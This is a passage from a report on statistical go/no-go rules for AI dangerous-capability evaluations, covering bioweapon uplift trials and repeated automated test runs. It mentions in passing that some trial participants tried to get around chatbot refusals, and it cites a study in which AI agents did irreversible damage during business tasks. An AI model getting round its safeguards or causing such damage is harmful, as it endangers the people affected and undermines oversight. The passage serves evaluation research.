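*Implementation and pratical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (2022) describes a rule of this kind. The sponsor first defines success in Phase 3, for instance as a significant result together with an 80% probability that the effect exceeds a minimum value. After Phase 2, the sponsor proceeds if the predicted chance of success is above 70% and stops if it is below 30%. The paper also describes a simpler rule with no Phase 3 forecast, under which the sponsor proceeds if Phase 2 alone gives a probability above 70% that the effect exceeds the minimum.

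When the first trial is small, the choice of prior can decide the outcome of such rules. Lee and colleagues apply a similar rule to the leg-ulcer pilot, which gives a go if the probability that the true difference exceeds 5 points is at least 75%. They consider a prior that carries little information, a pessimistic one centred on 4 points and an optimistic one centred on 7. A normal approximation with the pilot's own standard error gives probabilities of about 88% under the first prior, 57% under the pessimistic one and 91% under the optimistic one, so the same data from 31 patients lead to a go under all but the pessimistic prior.

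Assurance is also unreliable if the second trial enrols different people. *Probability of Success under Population Shift for Phase III Trial Planning* (2026) explains that Phase 3 patients are typically more varied than Phase 2 patients, which can make the drug's average effect smaller. It proposes adjusting the Phase 2 evidence to match the Phase 3 population. This adjustment would not be enough for an AI evaluator, because moving from an automated quiz to a trial with novices changes the task as well as the population.

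Drug companies use assurance. Thömmes and colleagues report a 2019 survey with 101 responses from statisticians and their colleagues, mostly about single trials and drug programmes. For decisions about whole programmes, 89% to 94% of respondents reported using assurance and 50% to 62% reported using ordinary power. About two thirds said their teams followed pre-specified rules always or almost always, but only 20% to 30% said all trial teams in their company used the same method. The sample was not representative, and the survey had no question about whether the rules had led to better decisions.

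### Confidence in the power of the next trial

Johnson compares assurance with a rule based on confidence limits for the power of the Phase 3 trial. Under this rule, a drug proceeds to Phase 3 if the Phase 2 data show with 80% confidence that this power is above 50%. Johnson justifies the 50% threshold by the rule of thumb that a drug that passes Phase 2 should have at least an even chance of succeeding in Phase 3.

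The comparison uses simulated trials of a drug that only has to be not much worse than an existing one. Phase 2 has 90 patients in each arm, and Phase 3 has 365. Johnson ran 10,000 simulations for each of three true effects, which correspond to a Phase 3 power of 2.5%, 50% and 91%. The table gives the percentage of simulations that ended in a go decision.

| Rule for a go | True power 2.5% | True power 50% | True power 91% |
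|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance at least 60% | 9.1% | 34.0% | 59.9% |
| Estimated power at least 80% | 7.9% | 32.9% | 60.6% |
| 80% confidence that power exceeds 50% | 3.4% | 19.3% | 42.8% |
| Assurance at least 75% | 2.3% | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Assurance at least 80% | 1.5% | 10.4% | 26.3% |

Johnson argues that the confidence rule is easier to understand because its error rate follows from its definition. Under that rule, a drug with exactly 50% power should get a go about 20% of the time, and in the simulation it got one 19.3% of the time. The corresponding figure for the assurance rule is 15.2%, which a sponsor couldn't work out from the phrase "assurance of at least 75%". Johnson concedes that a sponsor could simulate several assurance cut-offs and pick one with the desired error rates, which would be no different in principle.

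The numbers support that concession. The first two rules in the table perform almost equally well. Below them, each rule produces fewer false goes than the one above it but also fewer correct ones, so none is clearly best. With one outcome and fixed trial sizes, each rule amounts to a cut-off for the same Phase 2 estimate, so choosing between them mostly means choosing how high to set the cut-off.

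The confidence rule also stops 57% of the drugs that would have a 91% chance of success in Phase 3. Johnson notes that a larger Phase 2 trial would help without changing the 20% figure. But by a normal approximation, raising the chance of a go for these drugs to 80% would take about 550 patients per arm, more than in the Phase 3 trial. A small trial can't distinguish a drug with a 50% chance of success from one that will probably succeed. Automated screening runs cost much less than enrolling patients, so an AI evaluator has less reason to accept so many false no-goes.

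No published study appears to compare the CBQ with any of these rules, but a normal approximation to Johnson's set-up allows a rough comparison. If the CBQ only has to exceed the value that the Phase 3 trial tests against, a drug with 91% power gets a go about 33% of the time, which puts the rule between the two strictest in the table. If the CBQ has to reach statistical significance, this falls to about 8%. A lower confidence level for the first bound would raise both figures.

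Some evidence for confidence sets comes from the related problem of dividing participants between treatment and control after a pilot. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) shows that researchers who treat a small pilot's estimates as true can divide participants very badly, and may even leave one group empty. In simulations based on four field experiments, a rule that used a confidence set avoided these failures and was never appreciably worse than an even split. But when the data are uninformative, Yamin's rule stays close to an even split, whereas the CBQ, used as a go/no-go rule, leads to a no-go.

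## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Human uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to a model, usually serve as confirmatory evaluations. But many published trials were too small to show whether the model helped people a lot or not at all, so it remained unclear whether to run a larger trial. For these small trials, a "go" decision means running the larger one.

Three rules could guide that decision. Under a significance rule, the evaluator proceeds if a test rejects the hypothesis that the model gives no help. The other two rules require the evaluator to fix a worrying level of uplift in advance. Under a lower-bound rule, the evaluator proceeds if the lower confidence bound exceeds that level. Under an upper-bound rule, the evaluator proceeds unless the upper confidence bound is below it. Developers and researchers have not agreed on a worrying level, so this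 example uses a doubling of the success rate.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students researched five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Specialists who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10. With the model, the average score was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

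The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Because of this difference, the experts' larger gain does not show that expertise makes people better at using a model.

Whether the gains are significant depends on how many questions the trial was meant to answer. OpenAI ran 50 one-sided t-tests, which compare two averages, one for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants. It applied a Bonferroni correction. If the correction covered all 50 tests, each needed a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI notes in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had made no correction, the difference would have been significant.

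Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He argued that researchers need it when they try many unrelated tests and report the one that worked, but that this trial had the one obvious question of whether a model makes people more accurate. He called for a follow-up with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

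Marcus also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each task were a coin toss. This argument is weaker because the same people did all five tasks, so if the more able experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five comparisons would favour that group. The test of total accuracy avoids this problem by using one score per person.

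A correction for 50 tests is reasonable for claiming that GPT-4 helps with a particular stage. It is too strict for deciding whether to investigate further, and it left the trial with very little power. With 25 people in each arm, one uncorrected test has an 80% chance of a significant result if the true gain is about 0.7 standard deviations. After a correction for 50 tests, the gain would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects.

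OpenAI also doubted that statistical significance was the right standard, because a false negative may do far more harm than a false positive in a test meant to warn of danger. It did not know how large a gain would be meaningful.

The phrase "at most a mild uplift" is a claim about an upper bound, which a non-significant test cannot support. Suppose the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, and that this gain is significant at the one-sided 5% level. Its lower 95% bound is then above zero, and so less than 0.88 points below the estimate. The upper bound is the same distance above the estimate, so it could be almost 1.76 points. OpenAI could not say whether a gain of that size would be mild.

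OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. Marcus noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with the model and 1 of 25 without it. The ratio of these rates is 4, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.5 to 33. Because so few people scored that high, the data are compatible both with no help from the model and with a very large benefit.

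### RAND's red teams

The research organisation RAND published a similar study in the same month. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that 15 three-person groups each planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios. All the groups could use the internet, and some could also use one of two chatbots. Outside assessors scored the plans and considered none likely to succeed. RAND found no significant difference between groups with and without a chatbot, and announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh suggests that this conclusion may overstate the result, because the study covered only planning.

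RAND's announcement also presents a non-significant result as proof of no effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64. But with only 15 groups, even split eight against seven, the chatbots would have had to raise scores by about 1.3 standard deviations for an 80% chance of a significant result. Only an upper bound on the effect could have justified the announcement, and with so few groups that bound would almost certainly have been too high.

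Partway through the study, RAND enrolled a group of people with long experience of language models because other groups were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. This group's average score was almost double that of the corresponding groups. RAND inferred that the people in a group mattered more than whether they had a chatbot. When groups differ this much, a study needs many of them to detect the effect of a chatbot.

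### Active Site's laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, tested whether novices could carry out laboratory work, not just describe it. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous answers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had submitted them. The preregistered main outcome was completing a workflow of three laboratory tasks.

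Only nine people completed it, four in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). A one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.759, meaning that chance alone would put at least four of the nine successes in the model group about 76% of the time.

The ratio of the two success rates, or risk ratio, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The significance and lower-bound rules both give a no-go. The upper-bound rule gives a go, because the trial did not rule out a doubling. It would also give a go with a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is about 2.2.

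The trial was uninformative because far fewer people succeeded than the team expected. Hong and colleagues had used pilot simulations to estimate success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would give 90% power with about 75 people per group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. The internet group's success rate was only 6.6%, so the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. The team would have needed about 350 people per group for 90% power to detect a doubling of the rate itself. At 39 four-hour sessions per person, the two groups together would have spent more than 100,000 hours in the trial.

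The result looks more reassuring as a difference than as a ratio. Model access changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. That interval excludes the 21.6-point rise the team had planned to detect, but the ratio's interval still includes the same rise expressed as a ratio, 2.15. The measures disagree because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. An evaluator therefore has to say in advance whether the worrying level is a ratio or a number of extra successes. When success is rare, a ratio is probably the safer choice, because absolute rates depend heavily on the difficulty of the tasks and the time allowed.

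On the cell-culture task, where more than half of each group succeeded, the risk ratio was 1.25, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.62 and a p-value of 0.059. Whether this result was significant depended on the test. Hong and colleagues had registered a z-test, which relies on a normal approximation, but switched to Fisher's test before they knew who was in which group, because successes were too rare for the approximation. Successes were common on this task, however, and a z-test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.042. The interval is more useful than either p-value because it suggests that AI helped somewhat and rules out a doubling of the success rate.

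Hong and colleagues also reported results for the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of the model group completed the cell-culture task, against 62.5% of the internet group (p = 0.025). This comparison is less trustworthy than the one with all 153 people because it leaves out participants after random assignment. If access to models affected attendance, the two remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

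After seeing how few people had finished the workflow, the team fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks in the trial so that results on the easier tasks could inform estimates for the harder ones. They estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. A rough calculation from that interval puts the probability of more than a doubling at about one in eight. Under the rules that some drug sponsors use, these probabilities would lead to a go if the threshold were any benefit and a no-go if it were a doubling.

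The results for partial progress were clearer. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group got that far. The 22 comparisons are not independent, since people usually had to pass one step to reach the next, so the team estimated a single effect for each task. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. Counting steps gives more information about each participant than recording only success or failure. Partial progress also matters for misuse, because someone who gets further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish with more time.

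All these figures come from people who used the models however they chose after four hours of training. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Practised users might have gained more, so even a low upper bound from this trial would not have applied to them.

### The same generation of models on computer-based tasks

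Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with many of the same models. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. According to the paper, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

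The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. A ratio of odds is always further from one than the corresponding ratio of success rates. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.6. Starting from 5%, the ends of the published interval correspond to success-rate ratios of about 2.4 and 5.3. All three rules therefore give a go, including the lower-bound rule with a doubling as the worrying level.

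The estimate is based on a small number of people. Ten participants without a science background answered most of the question types, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Alternating removes differences between people from the comparison, which helps a small group produce a precise estimate. But ten people may not represent novices in general, however many questions they answer.

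One of the eight sets showed no gain. On a long virology design problem, the average score was 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If so, much of the uplift on other problems may have come from models helping people find information, which would help explain why models helped less with hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of both trials, suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

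Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 by itself and novices with models averaged 0.253. The model's own score would therefore have overstated what these novices could do with it, but may better indicate what more skilled users could do.

An evaluator who treated the computer-based trial as a screening evaluation would have gone ahead with the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial neither confirmed nor ruled out a large uplift, so an evaluator following the upper-bound rule would still need a larger trial.

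### Trials by Amazon and Anthropic in 2026

Gupta and colleagues, working at or with Amazon, asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start, a second worked without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter, much like the dual-criterion designs in drug trials. By that standard, they confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, although some plans in other areas received ratings equivalent to expert instruction.

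Gupta and colleagues separate screening signals from confirmed findings, which helps readers avoid treating every high score as proof of danger. But a failure to confirm uplift in the other three areas would be reassuring only if the upper bounds there were low. The revision comparison has the opposite problem, because nobody in the study revised a plan without the model. Some of any improvement on the second day may therefore reflect the extra day's work, which makes a false go more likely.

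Developers also publish trial results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its evaluations. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet.

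A significance rule would give a go on that result. Anthropic instead used a fixed threshold, and would have called the result notable only if the average had been below 1.8 errors. Other details allow a rough check of whether chance could explain the gap. None of the twelve made fewer than two critical errors, and at most two made fewer than four. With an average of 4.3, that means the lower 95% bound on the average cannot be much below 3. The lower bound is the one that matters for ruling the capability out, since fewer errors mean more capability. It is above 1.8, which supports Anthropic's conclusion about the average person in that group.

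An average may be the wrong thing to measure if one capable person could cause a catastrophe. In another trial of the same model, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. It would have treated even one plan as notable if graders had judged it both credible and substantially improved by the model. No plan met that standard, but with no successes in ten attempts, the upper 95% bound on the share of such people who would succeed is 26%.

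In the later system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having the capabilities it associates with known chemical and biological weapons. Once a developer assumes this, it no longer needs human trials to determine whether the model has those capabilities, and the trials become more useful for studying novel weapons or more skilled users.

### How the three rules compare

The table applies the rules to the results that are available as ratios, with a doubling as the worrying level.

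| Result | Ratio (95% interval) | Significance rule | Lower-bound rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: experts scoring at least 8 on one task | 4.0 (0.5 to 33) | No-go | No-go | Go |
| Hong and colleagues: full workflow | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | No-go | No-go | Go |
| Hong and colleagues: cell culture, everyone | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | No-go | No-go | No-go |
| Hong and colleagues: cell culture, regular attenders | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | Go | No-go | No-go |
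| Zhang and colleagues: all computer-based tasks | About 3.6 (2.4 to 5.3) | Go | Go | Go |

For someone worried about a large uplift, the significance rule puts some of these results in the wrong order. It gives a go to the regular attenders, whose gain was almost certainly smaller than a doubling, and a no-go to OpenAI's experts, who were four times as likely to reach the worrying score and might have gained far more. This happens because only the first result was precise. Small trials give less precise results, so an evaluator who runs one is more likely to get a no-go.

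The upper-bound rule avoids this, but its decisions depend on the worrying level. If that level were a tripling, the result for the full workflow would become a no-go, because the interval's upper bound is 2.62. The level also has to suit the task. On the cell-culture task, 62.5% of people succeed without a model, so the rate cannot double, and the rule would give a no-go even if everyone with a model succeeded. When success is common without a model, an evaluator could compare failure rates instead or choose a harder task.

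A more serious difficulty is the number of participants needed. If 6% of novices complete a workflow with or without a model, a trial needs about 400 people per group for an 80% chance that the upper confidence bound on the increase falls below a doubling. An upper-bound rule would therefore repeatedly require larger trials than anyone has run in a laboratory. That may be a reason to adopt safeguards without waiting for proof, or to measure partial progress, but an inconclusive trial still wouldn't show that the model gives little help.

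### Why the trials stay small

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies in biology, computer security, medicine and other fields. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000.

A trial with 110 people has about 55 in each group. If 10% of people succeed without a model, the trial has an 80% chance of a significant result only if at least about 28% succeed with one. A typical trial will therefore probably detect a near-tripling of the success rate but will often miss a doubling.

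Experts told Paskov and colleagues that specialists' time is expensive. One wanted to study lawyers but could only afford to recruit law students. The people of most interest, such as would-be attackers, are impossible to recruit, so researchers have to use students or professionals instead. OpenAI found that security and software added to the cost, and Walsh notes that the company paid its experts $100 an hour.

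Unlike drug trials, misuse trials also have to limit how much dangerous knowledge they spread. Every participant in OpenAI's study learned something about making biological threats, so OpenAI kept the number of participants low, although more would have made the result more precise. It also gave each task a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. Each time a developer repeats such a trial, it spreads more dangerous knowledge.

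Researchers cannot easily gather more evidence by repeating a trial on the next model. One expert said that an uplift study is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run", because a new model requires a new group of participants. Models may also change during a study, so early and late participants in a long trial may use different systems. Another expert described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available.

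Some remedies cost less than recruiting more people. Experts recommended measuring progress on parts of a task, and one advised estimating the size of an effect instead of only testing its direction. Paskov and colleagues also want policy to be based on several studies with different designs. Combining the results could narrow the confidence interval if the tasks and participants are similar enough for a single estimate to be meaningful.

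Even a narrower interval would describe only how skilled people were with AI at the time of the trial. One expert pointed out that safety decisions often depend on how well people will use a model a few years after its release, and another expected the same participants to perform differently after only six months. A developer that relies on an upper bound to justify a no-go would therefore need to review that bound as users become more skilled, even if the model doesn't change.

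## Automated evaluations with repeated runs

Automated runs cost much less than human trials, so an evaluator can often give a model the same kind of task hundreds of times, enough to support a claim that a capability is rare. But the claim also depends on how independent the runs are and on whether the evaluation brought out what the model can do.

### When every run fails

A model with capability rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound U is the rate at which that probability is 5%:

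(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small U the logarithm of 1 − U is close to −U. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". After 40 failures the exact bound is 7.2%, and the shortcut gives 7.5%.

An evaluator can also start from the concern rate and work out how many failures in a row would rule it out.

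| Concern rate | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A model that succeeds on 1% of runs has just under a 5% chance of failing 299 times in a row, so 299 straight failures rule out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 runs in total to rule out that rate.

A rule that demands 299 straight failures also leads to many false no-gos. A model with a success rate of 0.5%, half the concern rate, would fail all 299 runs only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of clearing that model, the evaluator needs about 2,000 runs and a rule that tolerates roughly a dozen successes.

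The 5% limit is only a convention, and an evaluator could instead derive the number of runs from how bad each mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator initially considers success rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, it takes 915 runs without a success to justify release. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

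### Two audits of published evaluations

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight public test suites that developers cite as evidence of safety. Most measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, so a "success" here is a harmful answer and the capability rate is a harm rate. The suites have too few prompts to compare two models reliably. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, the chance of finding a significant difference ranges from 15% with the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59% with the 2,100 of SafetyBench. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, one of the most widely cited suites, the chance is 23%.

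With 520 prompts, the first model would give 5.2 harmful answers on average and the second 2.6. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 2.8, which is more than the gap itself. The number of prompts per model for 80% power, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995] / 0.005²

or about 3,700.

Kaur notes that putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, so a suite much too small to compare two models can still rule out a rate of 1% in one of them. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But if the lowest rate that would cause concern is 0.1%, none of the eight suites is large enough to rule it out. A model with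 that rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time.

The contrast between 299 prompts and 3,700 somewhat overstates how many more prompts a comparison needs, because only the larger figure ensures an 80% chance of a useful result. With that same chance, bounding takes about 2,000 prompts for one model, and comparing takes 3,700 for each of two. Bounding still takes far fewer prompts. A developer who justifies a no-go by finding no significant increase over the previous model has therefore chosen the harder task, and may have had little chance of finding an increase.

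Kaur's audit assumes the same harm rates for every suite and varies only the number of prompts, even though the suites measure different things. For example, XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what suites of these sizes could detect, but it doesn't assess the quality of each suite.

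Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a dangerous capability as something the evaluator has to prove. Their null hypothesis is that the capability rate is at or above a safety threshold, and only rejecting it supports a claim of absence. When they applied this test to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

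Under this test, 20 runs can never show that a model's success rate is below 10%, because a model with a 10% rate fails all 20 runs 12% of the time. A developer who reports a negative finding from 20 runs anyway is treating a non-significant result as proof of absence, as RAND did.

### Stopping early

An evaluator who pays for each run may save money with *sequential testing*, which means checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear enough. The method began with ballistics testing for the US military in the Second World War, according to Medlin, Dennis and colleagues, who find that recent military testing has used it too little. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that it can save up to 40% of runs on average when the model lacks the capability being tested.

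They use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two rates. Suppose the concern rate is 10% and the evaluator is willing to dismiss a model with a rate of 2%. The evaluator tracks the probability of the results at a 2% rate divided by their probability at a 10% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If the ratio reaches 20, the evaluator concludes that the rate is below 10%. If it falls to 0.1, the evaluator stops and decides on a go.

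This limits the chance of a false no-go to 5%. Every series of results that ends in a no-go is at least 20 times as probable at 2% as at 10%. The probabilities at 2% cannot add up to more than 1, so those at 10% cannot add up to more than 1/20.

With these limits, 36 failures in a row are enough for a no-go, and each success raises the number of failures needed by about 19. Two successes in the first 12 runs are enough for a go. A fixed plan with similar error rates takes 76 runs and allows up to three successes. The sequential test takes about 53 runs on average if the true rate is 2%, and about 30 if it is 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the average is about 63, and some evaluations go well past 76. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also notes that early stopping saves little in close cases.

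The savings depend on the price of a run. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts Wald's test to check whether an AI agent has got worse after an update, puts each trial at between one cent and one dollar. At those prices, 23 fewer runs save at most $23. But a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars of computing, in which case 23 fewer runs save several thousand dollars for each capability.

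*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of runs chosen in advance. Recalculating it after every run and stopping at a favorable result therefore raises the error rate. Suppose the true rate is exactly 10%, and an evaluator checks the ordinary upper bound after each of up to 76 runs, stopping as soon as it drops below 10%. The bound will drop below 10% at some point in about 10% of evaluations, twice the intended error rate. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, built so that, with the stated probability, every interval contains the true rate. It lets the evaluator stop at any time without exceeding the intended error rate, but its intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

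Evaluators can also stop when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that ends an evaluation once a Bayesian interval for the score is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, the software would have avoided 57% to 97% of the trials. Stopping early changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

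These savings do not carry over to rare dangerous capabilities. Pilditch's tests used an interval width of five percentage points, which is too wide to show whether a rate is above or below 1%. A run of failures also narrows the interval quickly, so the software could stop just before the first success. Pilditch added a safeguard that treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine tests triggered it, because their lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately. An evaluator with a concern rate in mind would do better with a stopping rule based on that rate.

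### Repeated runs of the same tasks

This report has so far treated every run as independent evidence. In practice, evaluators often write a few tasks and run each one several times. A model that succeeds at a task once is more likely to succeed at it again, so a second run on the same task adds less information than a run on a new task.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, the model has the same success rate on every task. If ρ is 1, it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, so repeating a task tells the evaluator nothing. Kaur gives the standard correction, called the *design effect*, for tasks with m runs each:

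design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 40 runs in the example were eight tasks with five runs each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 runs carry about as much information as 13 independent runs. Six successes in 40 become roughly two in 13, and the lower confidence bound falls from 6.7% to about 2.8%.

The 2.8% is a rough figure. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is meant for a whole number of independent runs, and recommends a *beta-binomial* model instead, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. With eight tasks and ρ fixed at 0.5, this model gives a lower bound of about 3.7%. Either method brings the bound below 5%, so it wouldn't support a go for an evaluator who had set the concern rate at 5%.

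Dependence between runs is an even bigger problem for claims that a model lacks a capability. If all 40 runs fail and are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 7.2%, which rules out a rate of 10%. Under the beta-binomial model, the bound is about 15.5%, because the evaluator may have happened to pick eight tasks that this model can't do. To rule out an average success rate of 10% across tasks of this kind, the evaluator would need one of the following designs, with every run failing.

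| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 29 |
| 13 | 5 | 65 |
| 8 | 22 | 176 |

New tasks are therefore worth much more than repeats, but they also cost more, because an expert has to write each one while a repeat costs only the computing.

Correlations between runs of the same task can be large in practice. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) recorded when AI agents did irreversible damage during business tasks, and found a correlation of 0.21 across 100 combinations of model and task. At that level, 40 runs on eight tasks would be worth about 22 independent runs. Questions can also be related to each other, for instance when several are about the same passage of text. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports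 that allowing for this can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent questions, the questions would then be worth less than a ninth as many independent ones.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that evaluators report the intraclass correlation alongside the score, but they seldom report even the basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found no information about dependence and only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, which was for Anthropic's Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer, but Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can calculate a 95% interval for the share of prompts (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the share of answers,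 which is closer to what users would experience.

### When the repeats are what matters

Whether the correction is needed depends on which accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all questions of the same kind. If the evaluator cares only about the average over these eight tasks, differences between them are not a source of error, and the correction would make the interval too wide. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, shows that even the usual uncorrected interval is too wide in this case. Dangerous-capability tasks usually stand in for a wider class of harmful acts, so the evaluator usually needs to estimate accuracy on that wider class.

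An average over tasks can also hide the result that matters most. Six successes in 40 runs could mean that the model succeeded once on each of six tasks, or five times out of five on one task and once on another. The second pattern is more alarming if the task with five successes is a serious one. Five successes in five runs give a 95% lower bound of 55% on that task's success rate, or 36% with a Bonferroni correction for having picked the best of eight tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly notes that averaging can conceal how a model does in particular domains and on individual tasks.

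Repeats are essential when a model succeeds only occasionally. In Khurdi's study, which ran nine models on 20 tasks for a total of 2,128 runs, no model did damage in every run of a task. In the development phase, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time. The most capable model did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so an auditor would need 18 runs of that task for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to divide runs between new tasks, to learn how widely a capability extends, and repeats, to catch rare successes on a task that matters.

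### Clustered errors and hierarchical models

There are two main ways to calculate intervals that allow for dependence. The simpler is to treat each task as one observation. Anthropic recommends averaging the repeats of a question before calculating the standard error. It also recommends *clustering* the errors of related questions, which means treating each group of related questions as the unit sampled. The other way is a *cluster bootstrap*, which *ClawsBench* uses. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, each of which can be drawn more than once, and recalculates the average. *ClawsBench* does this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

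These methods work poorly when there are few tasks and successes are rare. If every run fails, every resampled set contains only failures, so the cluster bootstrap gives a zero-width interval at 0%, as the Wald interval does.

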